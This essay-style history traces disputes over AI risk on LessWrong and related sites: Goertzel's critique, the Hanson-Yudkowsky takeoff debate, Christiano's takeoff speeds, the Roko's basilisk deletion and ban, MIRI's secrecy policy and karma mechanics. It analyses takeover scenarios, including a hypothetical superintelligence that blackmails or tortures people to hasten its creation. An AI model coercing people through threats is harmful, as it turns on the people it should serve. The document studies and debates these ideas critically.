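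Goertzel had an interest in this conclusion, since the opposite one would have required him to stop work. His best argument against the Institute, that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely, was not enough, because even a fairly small probability of extinction could justify a great deal of caution. A LessWrong reader later raised a similar difficulty, wondering how Goertzel could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value and not see why his project alarmed anyone.

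### How LessWrong answered him

LessWrong's members discussed the essay at length in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel* (2010). Much of the early argument was about his first premise. One member defended the idea that intelligence beyond some point requires empathy, because an AI that destroyed people would permanently lose the gains from cooperating with them. Another commenter supported him by citing comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI better than people at every task could not do everything at once, so it would gain by leaving some of the work to them.

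Other members pointed out that comparative advantage shows only that trading with a less able partner is better than ignoring him. It doesn't cover the possibility that the AI takes people apart and uses the material for something more productive. If a group of people would produce one unit of what the AI wants, and machines made from the same matter would produce a hundred, the AI loses by trading. Human societies can seldom do this to each other, so economists can usually leave the possibility out.

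The member who defended empathy was heavily downvoted, but in his case someone told him why. The commenter said he kept showing that his hypothesis was possible without giving any reason to single it out, and so was "failing basic reasoning". The commenter admitted having once argued the same way and recommended Yudkowsky's essays. The dissenter called the criticism useful but thought his main failure was not making himself clear. The advice was courteous and quite specific, but it also meant that a critic of the Institute had to learn to argue in the style of its co-founder before members would take him seriously.

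In the same thread, a member made a better objection to Goertzel's second premise. The member wrote that the main worry about fragile values was that programmers underestimate how hard it is to put a nearly human set of values into a machine in the first place, not that such values would drift. Goertzel's point that values have been robust over history does not address that worry. His plan to teach an AI values by living and working with it does, but he offered it as a hope that still needed testing.

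Some people on LessWrong took seriously his complaint that nobody had written the argument down. On 1 November, three days after the essay, a LessWrong post titled *What I would like the SIAI to publish* linked to it and received 36 points. Readers asked him to support his statement that Nick Bostrom rejected the Scary Idea. Four years later Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he made much of the Institute's case in detail.

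Luke Muehlhauser invited Goertzel to a published exchange in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with the views they shared, including the belief that humanity was on a risky course in any case. The dialogue did not win over some readers, and one said it had made Goertzel seem a less careful thinker about AI. Under *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, a commenter defended him by arguing that evolution favours cooperative systems over ones with arbitrary goals. The reply was that this was at least a specific argument, and that without one there was no reason to think intelligence rules out any goal.

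AI companies have since done roughly the first half of what Goertzel recommended. They build systems, observe how these misbehave and adjust the next ones, while MIRI has given up its own theoretical programme. He does not seem to have caused this, and he said that most AI researchers already took his approach for granted. The systems came from training neural networks on huge amounts of text, not from OpenCog, and his forecast of five to ten years was wrong. Nobody has arranged the second half of his plan, in which humanity would decide together, on the basis of a tested theory, whether to go further.

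### Two authors on one blog

Hanson had been trying to get people to examine the singularity critically since the 1990s. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on the novelist Vernor Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians list that September.

Ten years later Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of Overcoming Bias. Hanson had founded the blog, so this time Yudkowsky was closer to being the guest. In November and December 2008 they used it to argue about AI takeoff, writing essays in turn under their own names, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman.

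Hanson's position makes the debate a poor guide to how an ordinary hostile commenter fared on the blog. The blog had no voting in 2008, so contributors who disliked a comment could only answer it, put up with it or delete it. The surviving threads therefore don't show how often contributors deleted critics' comments.

Yudkowsky argued that a single AI, starting from one project, might rise from insignificance to overwhelming power in a very short time. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2013), summarising the debate, put that time at "perhaps weeks or even hours". The argument depends on feedback. Writing, science and computers had each helped people to invent more, but people's brains had stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving its ability to make further improvements.

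A simple equation shows why this might matter. Let C be the AI's capability, and suppose that it improves itself at a rate that depends on how capable it already is:

dC/dt = k × C^r

If r is less than 1, each doubling of C takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, until C reaches a physical limit. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would either fizzle out or explode, because the returns were unlikely to be balanced finely enough for it to improve at a comfortable pace.

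His two main pieces of evidence were human evolution and the first nuclear reactor. Our brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, have much the same parts, and did not require stronger natural selection to evolve, yet only people build cities. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by piling up layers of uranium and graphite. Little happened until each neutron was producing slightly more than one successor on average. At 1.0006 successors, the output doubled every two minutes. These examples show that a small change can sometimes have an enormous effect, but they don't show that AI research contains such a threshold or where it would be.

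Hanson thought very fast growth was possible. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, the farming economy about every thousand years, and the industrial economy about every fifteen. The shift to farming multiplied the speed of growth by about 250, and the shift to industry by about 65. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double every few weeks or months, and he thought machine intelligence might well cause one.

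Hanson disputed that the growth would be *local*. In an essay of 12 November, *Fund UberTool?*, he imagined a company that asked investors for money to make tools that would help it make better tools, until it was ready to take over one industry after another. He thought investors would be right to laugh, because any firm's tools depend on thousands of things that other people make. He compared the company with Douglas Engelbart, who introduced the computer mouse and had set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make his own team better at building tools. Engelbart's ideas spread widely, but his laboratory never pulled far ahead. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, with many teams improving different parts and the ones that traded and copied beating any that worked alone.

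Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left the most important component, the human brain, unchanged. Near the end of the debate, Hanson responded by estimating that an AI would need about sixty doublings of its capability, or roughly one every three hours, to go from unimportance to world domination in a week. He saw no evidence of anything like that in the history of computing or business.

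By this time they also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had already tested on many other cases, and he thought Yudkowsky was relying on new ones that fitted only the story he was telling. Yudkowsky thought the old cases were no guide to a machine that redesigns itself, because none of them involved one. Hanson's method was sounder, since anybody can exempt a forecast from past experience by calling its subject unprecedented. But machines that redesign themselves really would be unprecedented, so his method could have missed them.

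### What ownership was worth

Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong soon afterwards, but he and Hanson kept up the argument. They debated live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 at the end. Hanson reported the result but warned that contrarians usually gain votes at such events.

Muehlhauser then asked Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, to summarise the dispute. In 2013 MIRI, the organisation Hanson was criticising, published the debate as a free ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Its 730 pages contain both men's essays, the guest posts, the transcript from Jane Street, Sotala's summary and a new technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson's criticism also reached people outside the forums. An economics blogger at Econlib sided with him on the speed of takeoff, and was surprised only that Hanson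 found superintelligence plausible at all.

None of Loosemore's objections got this treatment. Owning a blog helped Hanson because his arguments appeared as short titled essays at permanent addresses, and Yudkowsky had to answer them in front of an audience they shared. Hanson also had advantages that no forum had given him, since he was a professor of economics, he was polite, and Yudkowsky respected him.

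Goertzel owned more outlets than Hanson did, but his Scary Idea essay got only a long thread and a dialogue, nothing on the scale of the book. His outlets helped other people more than they helped him. He founded a series of academic conferences on general AI, and the 2008 conference, AGI-08, included Hibbard's paper *Open Source AI* and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives of goal-seeking machines. Omohundro's paper became a standard reference for Goertzel's opponents. A critic shut out by one owner could go to another, as long as the owners disagreed.

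### From Go to the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2014 Hanson was still making the same distinction. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people, but hard to accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources overtakes everyone else within weeks. The 'Eliezer Yudkowsky' article on the critical site RationalWiki quotes him on this.

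Three years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games. After three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky considered this evidence for his side, because one fairly simple method had replaced much accumulated human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go was a single task and that a general intelligence might need a vast number of such tools.

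Language models later provided clearer evidence on this point, mostly against Hanson. In 2008 he had praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed millions of common-sense facts into a database, because he expected a capable AI to need a huge stock of knowledge that many people had built up. Language models do need that knowledge, but they learn it from ordinary text with a single general method. Yudkowsky has said that deep learning generalised faster and earlier than even he had argued to Hanson. But Yudkowsky was wrong to imagine that a small project with the right insight might be enough, since the leading models need data centres that only a few very rich companies can afford.

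Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training on human feedback, restated the case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He gave "slow takeoff" a testable definition, in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the economy would still look fairly normal until shortly before explosive growth began.

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some valuable task, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. This applies to AI research too, so weaker systems will already have sped it up by the time a very strong one arrives. He also had an answer to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so large gains were available once it began to favour those abilities. AI companies try to make their systems useful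 at every step, which leaves fewer such gains. Even in Christiano's slow takeoff, the economy would double in four years, growing several times faster than it does today. He thought a slow takeoff would transform the world sooner than a fast one, because weaker AI would have large effects before the strongest arrived.

Christiano kept Hanson's gradual and widely shared growth but dropped the need for many separate tools, which is the closest the dispute came to *absorption*. He was by then an established researcher on AI safety, and Yudkowsky debated him at length in late 2021. They looked for a question on which they would bet differently and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to a similar result. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached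 that standard. The result favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because neither man had thought it likely and two companies achieved it in the same month.

The tie between the two companies also fits Hanson's expectation that no single project would leave the others far behind. By Christiano's test, takeoff of either kind has not begun, because the world economy is growing at about 3% a year and would take more than twenty years to double. That does not refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about an AI that can do all of AI research without help.

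## The deletion of Roko's post and the five-year ban on its subject

Hanson and Goertzel could publish what they liked on their own sites, but Yudkowsky could delete anything on LessWrong. In July 2010 he deleted a post by a member, Roko, and banned discussion of its subject, a ban that lasted five years. He did not ban Roko, who closed his own account soon afterwards. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and is now far more famous than anything Hibbard or Loosemore wrote. Roko meant it as an objection to Yudkowsky's plans for Friendly AI, though most retellings treat it as a kind of ghost story.

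### A threat from a machine that does not exist

Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to pursue what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Roko argued on 23 July 2010 that an AI with this goal might be cruel. It would want to exist as soon as possible, so it might have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about the dangers of AI and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people give more. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", and concluded that nobody should build such an AI. When a commenter said that threats like these would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

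His argument depended on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, an article first published on LessWrong in 2015, explains the background with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing.

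Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, a player considers only what a choice causes. Defecting pays $5 more if the other player cooperates and $1 more if the other player defects, so two players who follow the theory both defect and get $1 each. But if a player faces an exact copy of herself, both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory accounts for such links between decisions even when neither decision causes the other. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory does too, and in its most popular version a player chooses a whole policy in advance instead of one action at a time. Players who reason this way can strike a bargain without meeting or even living at the same time, which is called acausal trade.

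Roko replaced the bargain with blackmail. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is a program that somebody will run later. Alice has read Bob's code and knows that he will do things she hates unless she leaves him a large sum of money. If she is certain that Bob will exist, his threat can influence her before he exists. A Bob who followed causal decision theory would never carry out the threat, because by then Alice would already have paid or not paid. A Bob who followed timeless decision theory might carry it out, because Alice's accurate prediction of him links her choice to his.

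### Why hardly anyone accepts it

For a reader of Roko's post to be in real danger, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence that considers torturing a few people a fair price for arriving sooner.
2. It follows a decision theory that can give it a reason to carry out a threat after the threat has stopped being useful.
3. The reader can predict its decisions accurately enough to know whether it would really carry out the threat.
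4. The reader would give in to the threat.

Yudkowsky rejected the first assumption because torture and blackmail go against the human values the AI would follow. Most people reject the second, since an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for their past actions. Yudkowsky considered this the most obvious objection but not a decisive one. Many philosophers doubt that rational players must always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and most theories that let such players cooperate also weaken this objection.

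The third assumption is probably the least realistic. Suppose that getting help from people in the past is worth B to the AI, and that punishing those who refused costs it C. Let p₁ be the chance that people help if the AI really will punish them, and p₀ the chance that they help if it is bluffing. Then the AI's gain from actually punishing people is:

(p₁ − p₀) × B − C

If people cannot tell a real threat from a bluff, p₁ equals p₀ and the AI only loses C. It would do better to let them believe in the threat and then not carry it out. Two programs that could read each other's code might avoid this problem. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

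The fourth assumption fails if people adopt a policy of never giving in, because blackmailers have no reason to threaten someone who is known to refuse. In a discussion unconnected with Roko, Yudkowsky showed how such a policy might work when two people have $10 to divide. If the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave both of them with nothing, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand would then earn slightly less than $5 on average, less than a request for a fair half would. A LessWrong reader later raised a separate objection, that many kinds of AI might one day exist and make competing offers to people in the present.

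These are good reasons, but they are informal. Neither timeless nor updateless decision theory has a complete mathematical statement, and nobody has proved either that agents who follow them would resist blackmail or that they would give in. The Alignment Forum article says that if such a theory turned out to be open to blackmail, this would be evidence against it.

### The deletion and the protests

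Yudkowsky first replied in the comments under the post, where he called Roko an idiot, wrote partly in capitals, and announced that he was banning the post. The reply was abusive, but it also answered Roko's objection. Yudkowsky argued that agents should accept acausal trades that benefit everyone and ignore all acausal blackmail, and he doubted that anybody knew enough about a distant superintelligence to give it a motive. He then deleted the post and the whole discussion, including his own answer, and the ban prevented members from repeating that answer.

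Some members who had read the post supported Yudkowsky. One thought it carried two dangers, one very unlikely but extremely bad, and a lesser one that had already happened. Roko had mentioned that somebody at the Institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Another member understood that Yudkowsky had seen similar things harm SL4 and wanted to protect the community. Roko seems to have come to believe that spreading the idea was dangerous, and he later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

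Opponents doubted that anyone could estimate the effect of one blog post on the future of AI, or even tell whether the effect was good or bad. One of them argued that deleting posts might itself increase the danger by making people who worried about AI look like "paranoid nutjobs".

A defender of the ban replied that censorship is usually wrong because censors are protecting their own power or preventing people from doing something. He said this case was different because the idea did not deserve protection if it was false, and no informed person would want to read it if it was true. Others pointed out that the ban also covered explanations of *why* the idea was false, and that people learn a lot by studying mistakes. One defender admitted that they could not give their full reasons for thinking the idea dangerous without describing it, so they were asking other members to take their word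 for it.

In about October 2010, one member protested by threatening to raise the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster by 0.0001%, or one in a million, every time Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. With a world population of about seven billion, each increase would equal about 7,000 expected deaths from extinction. On 10 December the member wrote that Yudkowsky had deleted something earlier that day and that, as far as he could estimate, he had carried out the threat twenty minutes later.

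He defended himself in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (2010), comparing the penalty to a fine for driving without a seat belt. He wrote that since he was subject to Yudkowsky's laws about dangerous ideas, Yudkowsky was subject to his own. He was also improving an automated way to find deleted comments. Readers voted the post down to −75. The score still appears in the list of links under *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong discussion from the same week.

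By the protester's account, Yudkowsky thought the only correct response was to ignore the threat. That was consistent with the policy he had recommended towards blackmail by superintelligences. The protester had no power to delete anything, and may have felt that he had no other way to penalize someone who did. But he was threatening billions of people who had no part in the quarrel, and if Yudkowsky had given in, anyone else who wanted to run LessWrong could have tried the same thing.

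Enforcement had loosened well before the ban ended. In 2014 members discussed the idea on LessWrong in threads about a magazine article and a web comic. In October 2015 LessWrong published its own explanation of Roko's argument, and a member announced that the ban was no longer in effect, though moderators might still delete particularly poor discussions. Since then, members have published posts such as *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, which opens by advising anxious readers to stop and come back when they can think clearly about it. Such a warning lets readers decide whether to continue, and Yudkowsky could have used one in 2010.

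### The reasons Yudkowsky gave

In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky said he deleted the post to spare people horrible nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail.

In a longer explanation on Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said he had been shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had "promptly posted it to the public Internet". Yudkowsky had never thought Roko's version could be right, but he feared that some unknown variant might be. He thought nobody could benefit from reading about any of them, so it didn't matter how likely they were to work. He admitted that he had acted "very foolishly" in shouting at Roko, and regretted not making clear that he disagreed with him. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, he has called removing the post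 "a huge mistake".

The two explanations are compatible. In 2010 Yudkowsky already thought that people could refuse to be blackmailed, and that probably nobody knew the "sufficient detail". But a reader of his 2010 comment could easily have missed this. He wrote that Roko had just done something that might give superintelligences a stronger motive for "extremely evil things", and he said nothing about variants. In 2015 a LessWrong reader took the comment as evidence that Yudkowsky had been genuinely scared and had thought the argument could at least be repaired. Another member answered that Yudkowsky had since said much the same himself. The nightmares, the only harm anybody had reported, do not appear in the 2014 passages that the Alignment Forum article quotes.

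Yudkowsky's claim that the post could benefit nobody is the weakest part of his defence. If the goal he had proposed for a Friendly AI might lead it to threaten people, its designers needed to know. Roko was wrong about this, but the designers could only find that out by examining the argument. A better criticism of Roko is that he could have made his point privately, or with an example that by his own reasoning did not endanger his readers.

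### How the idea became famous

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to the LessWrong article on RationalWiki, a site critical of many of LessWrong's ideas. The editor wrote that Yudkowsky and "the other great rationalist" were deleting an idea they really believed was too horrible to know about. The only evidence was Yudkowsky's behaviour.

The subject later got its own article. The editor who started it said that LessWrong readers obsessed with the idea had been emailing him. They knew it was silly, but it worried them, and they could not discuss it on LessWrong. He put up the article because answering them one at a time took too long, and the emails stopped. By this account, the ban led directly to the page that did most to spread the idea, and it also kept frightened people from getting reassurance from the members best able to give it.

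For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the affair, and its editors misunderstood Roko's purpose. They presented his argument as a reason to support Yudkowsky's project, or even to give it money, when Roko had offered it as a reason to stop. Journalists repeated the mistake, which made the story more damaging by suggesting that the Institute was frightening people into donating.

In July 2014, David Auerbach wrote in *Slate*'s "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" that some LessWrong members accepted all the necessary assumptions, which made the idea "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them. He gave no evidence of this beyond the moderation. The web comic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk later that year. In *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, members complained that RationalWiki's page came first in Google's results while Yudkowsky's explanation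 was buried in comments. One member said he was grateful for the affair because he had idealised Yudkowsky to an unhealthy degree and it had shown him that Yudkowsky was human.

The idea continued to attract publicity after the ban. The musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 video, and in 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun, looked it up and found that she had already used it, according to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. The anthropologist Beth Singler analysed the idea as a form of implicit religion in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). Her title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case the alternative is hell.

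These dates only partly support the popular view that the ban made the idea famous. The deletion did not cause an immediate sensation outside LessWrong, and wide coverage came four years later. But the ban was still formally in force when *Slate* wrote about the idea, and Auerbach used it as his evidence that people took the idea seriously. In a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers, 323 said they had read Roko's argument in his own post, 314 on RationalWiki and 234 on LessWrong's wiki. Even among these readers, about four in five had learned of the argument from someone other than Roko.

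The ban very probably increased the idea's fame, mainly by leaving its critics as the only people explaining it. Roko's other posts attracted no such attention, and a rejected argument with a few critical comments under it would have given journalists much less to write about. However, a story about a vengeful machine god might have spread even without the ban. A LessWrong reader also warned against concluding that censorship always backfires, because people only hear about the attempts that fail.

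The same survey suggests that few readers believed the argument or suffered much from it. Of those who answered, 72% thought it was wrong and 5% thought it was correct, including eight people who also said they did not know what the argument was. The remaining 23% gave a qualified yes, saying its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. About 94% had worried about it for an hour at most or not at all, and eight people had worried for more than a month. People who had been badly upset might have avoided the survey or the questions, so these figures may understate the harm.

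### Decision theory during the ban

MIRI kept publishing on how agents can cooperate by predicting one another, which suggests that the ban on Roko's idea did not extend to the theory behind it. Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory is dated 2010, the year of the ban. In 2014 MIRI's researchers and their collaborators published proofs that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even if they are not identical. Alice and Bob need this same ability. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a successor to timeless decision theory, called functional decision theory.

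Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that he knew of other obstacles to Roko's argument but would not describe them, in case somebody found a way round the ones he had described. According to the RationalWiki article, he also did not consider open discussion of acausal trade with possible superintelligences provably safe. He may therefore have held back work on blackmail in particular, though outsiders could not measure how much. Ridicule, which would have continued after the ban ended, may also have put people off the subject.

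### MIRI's secrecy from 2018

In November 2018 MIRI adopted a much broader policy of secrecy. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of its new results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. His main worry was that work on making AI safe might also help people build dangerous AI sooner. He gave two examples from mathematics to show why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors, and inventing it could never have made computers faster. Probability theory could not be used on its own to recognise pictures of cats, but researchers later relied on it to build programs that could. An insight into AI safety might resemble either example, and it could take years to find out which.

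Soares had other reasons too. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where they knew that nothing they said would be shared. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time, and few outsiders found them useful. He expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get criticism, and said that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier.

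Yudkowsky had thought in 2010, as Soares did, that it is safest to withhold an idea when nobody can tell whether it is dangerous. But Yudkowsky feared that an idea would harm its readers, while Soares feared helping engineers. Yudkowsky also removed another person's published post, whereas MIRI only declined to publish its own work.

Soares does not mention Roko, and he attributes the timing of the policy to MIRI's improved finances and the lower priority it gave to outreach. The policy may be connected to the events of 2010, since several of the same people were involved, but this is conjecture. Some of MIRI's caution also predated the policy. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, by then a MIRI board member, as saying that MIRI had tried to make sure timeless decision theory was not dangerous before releasing it.

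MIRI's policy of keeping its newest AI research private did not end public work on decision theory, the field that had produced Roko's argument. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which announced the policy, also linked to several new posts comparing causal decision theory with its rivals.

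## Votes in place of bans: critics on LessWrong, 2010 to 2014

Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post was unusual for LessWrong. The moderators later said they had banned fewer than one account a year on average, excluding spammers. It was mostly readers who hid unwanted comments, by voting them down. The Singularity Institute's critics and supporters disagreed about whether this was any fairer than a ban.

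### How a comment disappears

LessWrong ran on software borrowed from the discussion site Reddit, and each reader could add one point to a comment's score or take one away. In April 2009, Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Zero-based karma coming through* that the developers had stopped writers from voting for themselves, so every comment started at zero. One of the developers added in the comments that members could now cast only as many downvotes as they had points of karma, though upvotes had no cap. He wanted the cap to stop people from registering new accounts and voting everything down. When it surprised some ordinary users, he raised it to four times a member's karma. By default, the site collapsed any comment with a score below −4 until a reader clicked to see it.

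The cap restricted unpopular members most. A member with karma K could cast 4K downvotes in total, so each point lost also took away four future downvotes. One critic reported needing 413 more points before being able to downvote anything. Popular writers had plenty of downvotes, because an article in the site's main section earned ten points for each upvote. When one member complained that the formula gave control to a high-karma elite, another asked whether a cap on upvotes would have counted as evidence of the same thing.

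In late August 2012 the developers began deducting five karma points from anyone who replied beneath a heavily downvoted comment. They also hid the whole exchange from the list of recent comments, where regular readers looked for new discussion. The member who publicised the change gave the threshold as −4, though others said −3. Members also recalled vaguely that low karma restricted how much a person could post. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023) describes explicit limits of this kind for the present site.

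Suppose that in the autumn of 2012 a fairly new member with 20 points comments that takeoff will last decades, and nobody upvotes her. Suppose also that the penalty applies at −4 or lower and that comments still collapse below −4.

| What happens | Comment's score | Her karma | Her downvote allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She posts the comment | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| One reader votes it down | −1 | 19 | 76 |
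| Three more do the same | −4 | 16 | 64 |
| She replies to explain herself and pays the fee | −4 | 11 | 44 |
| A fifth reader votes it down | −5 | 10 | 40 |

The thread drops out of the recent comments at the fourth downvote, and the comment itself collapses at the fifth. The commenter has now lost half her karma through five readers' downvotes and one attempt to explain herself. She may still not know what was wrong, and anyone who replies to tell her loses five points. Sympathetic readers can restore the comment with upvotes. One member pointed out that the penalty even encouraged people to upvote a bad comment so that they could reply without losing points.

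The penalty was supposed to discourage people from answering trolls, but many members disliked it. One had already incurred it twice for answering people who, in that member's opinion, had only said something unpopular. Another doubted that even a quarter of the comments at −3 came from trolls. A third argued that readers minded such replies less than Yudkowsky did, and that he was using the software to multiply his own downvote by six. Yudkowsky had told a moderator that June that he thought the problem needed a software fix. So although readers cast the votes, he had a large say in what a vote would do. Readers also downvoted him, and one of his comments stood at −19 during this argument.

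### "Use it or USENET"

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009), which people were still linking to in 2026, Yudkowsky had explained what he thought downvotes were for. He described how a good forum declines. A fool joins, and if he is articulate enough, the other members feel obliged to correct him, so he dominates the conversation. A second fool arrives and the two start talking to each other. The members with the highest standards leave first, because they have better places to go. At every stage the harm seems too small to justify censorship, so the moderators wait too long. Yudkowsky blamed an instinct against letting anyone become a chieftain, and wrote that moderators "need urging on, not restraining".

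On LessWrong he wanted the readers to do this work. Some hesitated to downvote a comment because they worried that they merely disagreed with it or disliked its author. He told them that "nine times out of ten at least" the comment really was poor. The essay ends, "You have the downvote. Use it or USENET." Usenet was an older network of discussion groups whose decline he remembered.

The nine-in-ten figure was a guess about the situation that matters most to a critic, when readers can't tell whether they object to the reasoning or the conclusion. Yudkowsky advised such readers to assume it was the reasoning. Some of the first commenters were uneasy. One, who had preferred correcting mistakes to voting them down, said the essay had changed his mind, although he was very unsure of his own judgement. Someone else answered that people shouldn't downvote what they don't understand, because this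 would pull the discussion down to the level of the least competent. A newcomer who had already earned over 50 points confessed to being "a complete poser" who barely knew the site's vocabulary.

Readers had criticised the 2006 ban, arguing that a party to a quarrel should not judge it. *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* addresses this only in part. Yudkowsky said that he usually supported moderators even when they were on the other side of a dispute, and that anyone who disliked the person running a forum should walk away, as he had once done. Walking away is good advice if there is somewhere comparable to go, but in 2010, people who wanted to argue about the Institute's ideas with others who had read them had few alternatives to LessWrong.

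Voting addresses this objection by taking the decision away from the owner, but many of LessWrong's members had come there because they admired Yudkowsky's essays, so they were hardly independent judges of his Institute. In a later discussion under *Discourse Norms*, a member who had grown up on different forums disagreed with Yudkowsky about what ruins forums. The member had seen communities spoiled by people who voted according to their beliefs, whatever the quality of the arguments, and by moderators who helped their friends. Both Yudkowsky and the member were generalising from the forums they knew.

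### The public relations dispute

In mid-August 2010, about three weeks after Roko's post was deleted, a graduate student in pure mathematics posting as multifoliaterose tested how LessWrong would respond to a direct attack on the Institute. His *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) argued that people judge a cause by its advocates, so an advocate who sounds absurd or self-important makes them less willing to think about it. He quoted Yudkowsky saying that he knew of nobody else at present who could take over his project. The student wrote that listeners could not check such claims even if they were true, and that he had met clever people who lost interest in the whole subject because of them. He concluded that Yudkowsky had increased the danger he was trying to reduce. He thought donations to the Institute probably did more harm than good, and urged donors to withhold money until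 its staff took more care. He also called Yudkowsky admirable and reported that Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Institute, thought its overall effect was positive.

Many readers agreed with him. One newcomer called the post an understatement and gave the treatment of Roko as the worst example. Another was encouraged to see other critics "start coming out of the woodwork" once somebody had started criticising. Two members checked LessWrong against the same published lists of cult characteristics, and one concluded that it was probably a cult while the other concluded that it probably wasn't.

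The Institute's defenders replied in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. One commenter preferred a few excellent allies to a crowd of lukewarm ones. Another admired Yudkowsky for answering strange questions honestly on video, and thought evasive answers would lose him more respect than odd ones. A third explained that the staff had not replied because they were busy running the Singularity Summit, their annual conference, and called the timing "either very ironic or very Machiavellian".

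One commenter saw a more basic problem than publicity. He or she argued that scientists who study other dangers, such as epidemics, have to convince peer reviewers and government funders, so they face rigorous criticism early and become more persuasive. The commenter thought the Institute had too little contact with such reviewers and funders, or with AI researchers at universities. This objection was stronger than the original one because the Institute could not have answered it with better manners.

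The student wrote three more critical posts within a week. *Other Existential Risks* has a score of 40, *The Importance of Self-Doubt* has 28, and *Transparency and Accountability* has 20. On 1 October he published a list of eight mistakes he had made. *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* has a score of 50. He regretted starting during the conference, making personal remarks about Yudkowsky, and not showing a draft to anybody at the Institute first. Long conversations with Shulman had since convinced him that he had misunderstood some of the Institute's policies and had not known about some of its useful work.

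The scores fell as the series went on, and the apology scored highest, but every post finished well above zero. The author himself considered the later posts weaker because he had written them while upset. He believed that his mistakes had stopped some of the people he hoped to influence from taking him seriously. In a note added to the first post in 2014, he said that he still considered his concerns legitimate but less important than he had thought, and that they no longer applied to the organisation, which had changed a great deal. He didn't claim credit for the change. His objection was partly answered, mostly in private conversation rather than by votes.

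### Alexander Kruel asks the experts

That student had begun his series partly in response to another sceptic, Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu. Earlier that August, in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Kruel had complained that the Institute's estimates seemed to depend on one another and that he could not judge them independently. Kruel also wrote the November post that received 36 points, in which he asked the Institute to publish its argument in full.

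Kruel was more provocative in the comments on the public relations post. He linked to partly blanked-out images of the discussion Yudkowsky had deleted, and said he would do so even if it got him banned. A member asked him to stop because the reminders distressed people who were trying not to think about the subject. Kruel replied that outsiders would laugh if they knew everything the community believed. Another commenter thought he had a point, since a forum could hardly ban such a topic and expect to look down-to-earth. Kruel was not banned, and he went on posting for years.

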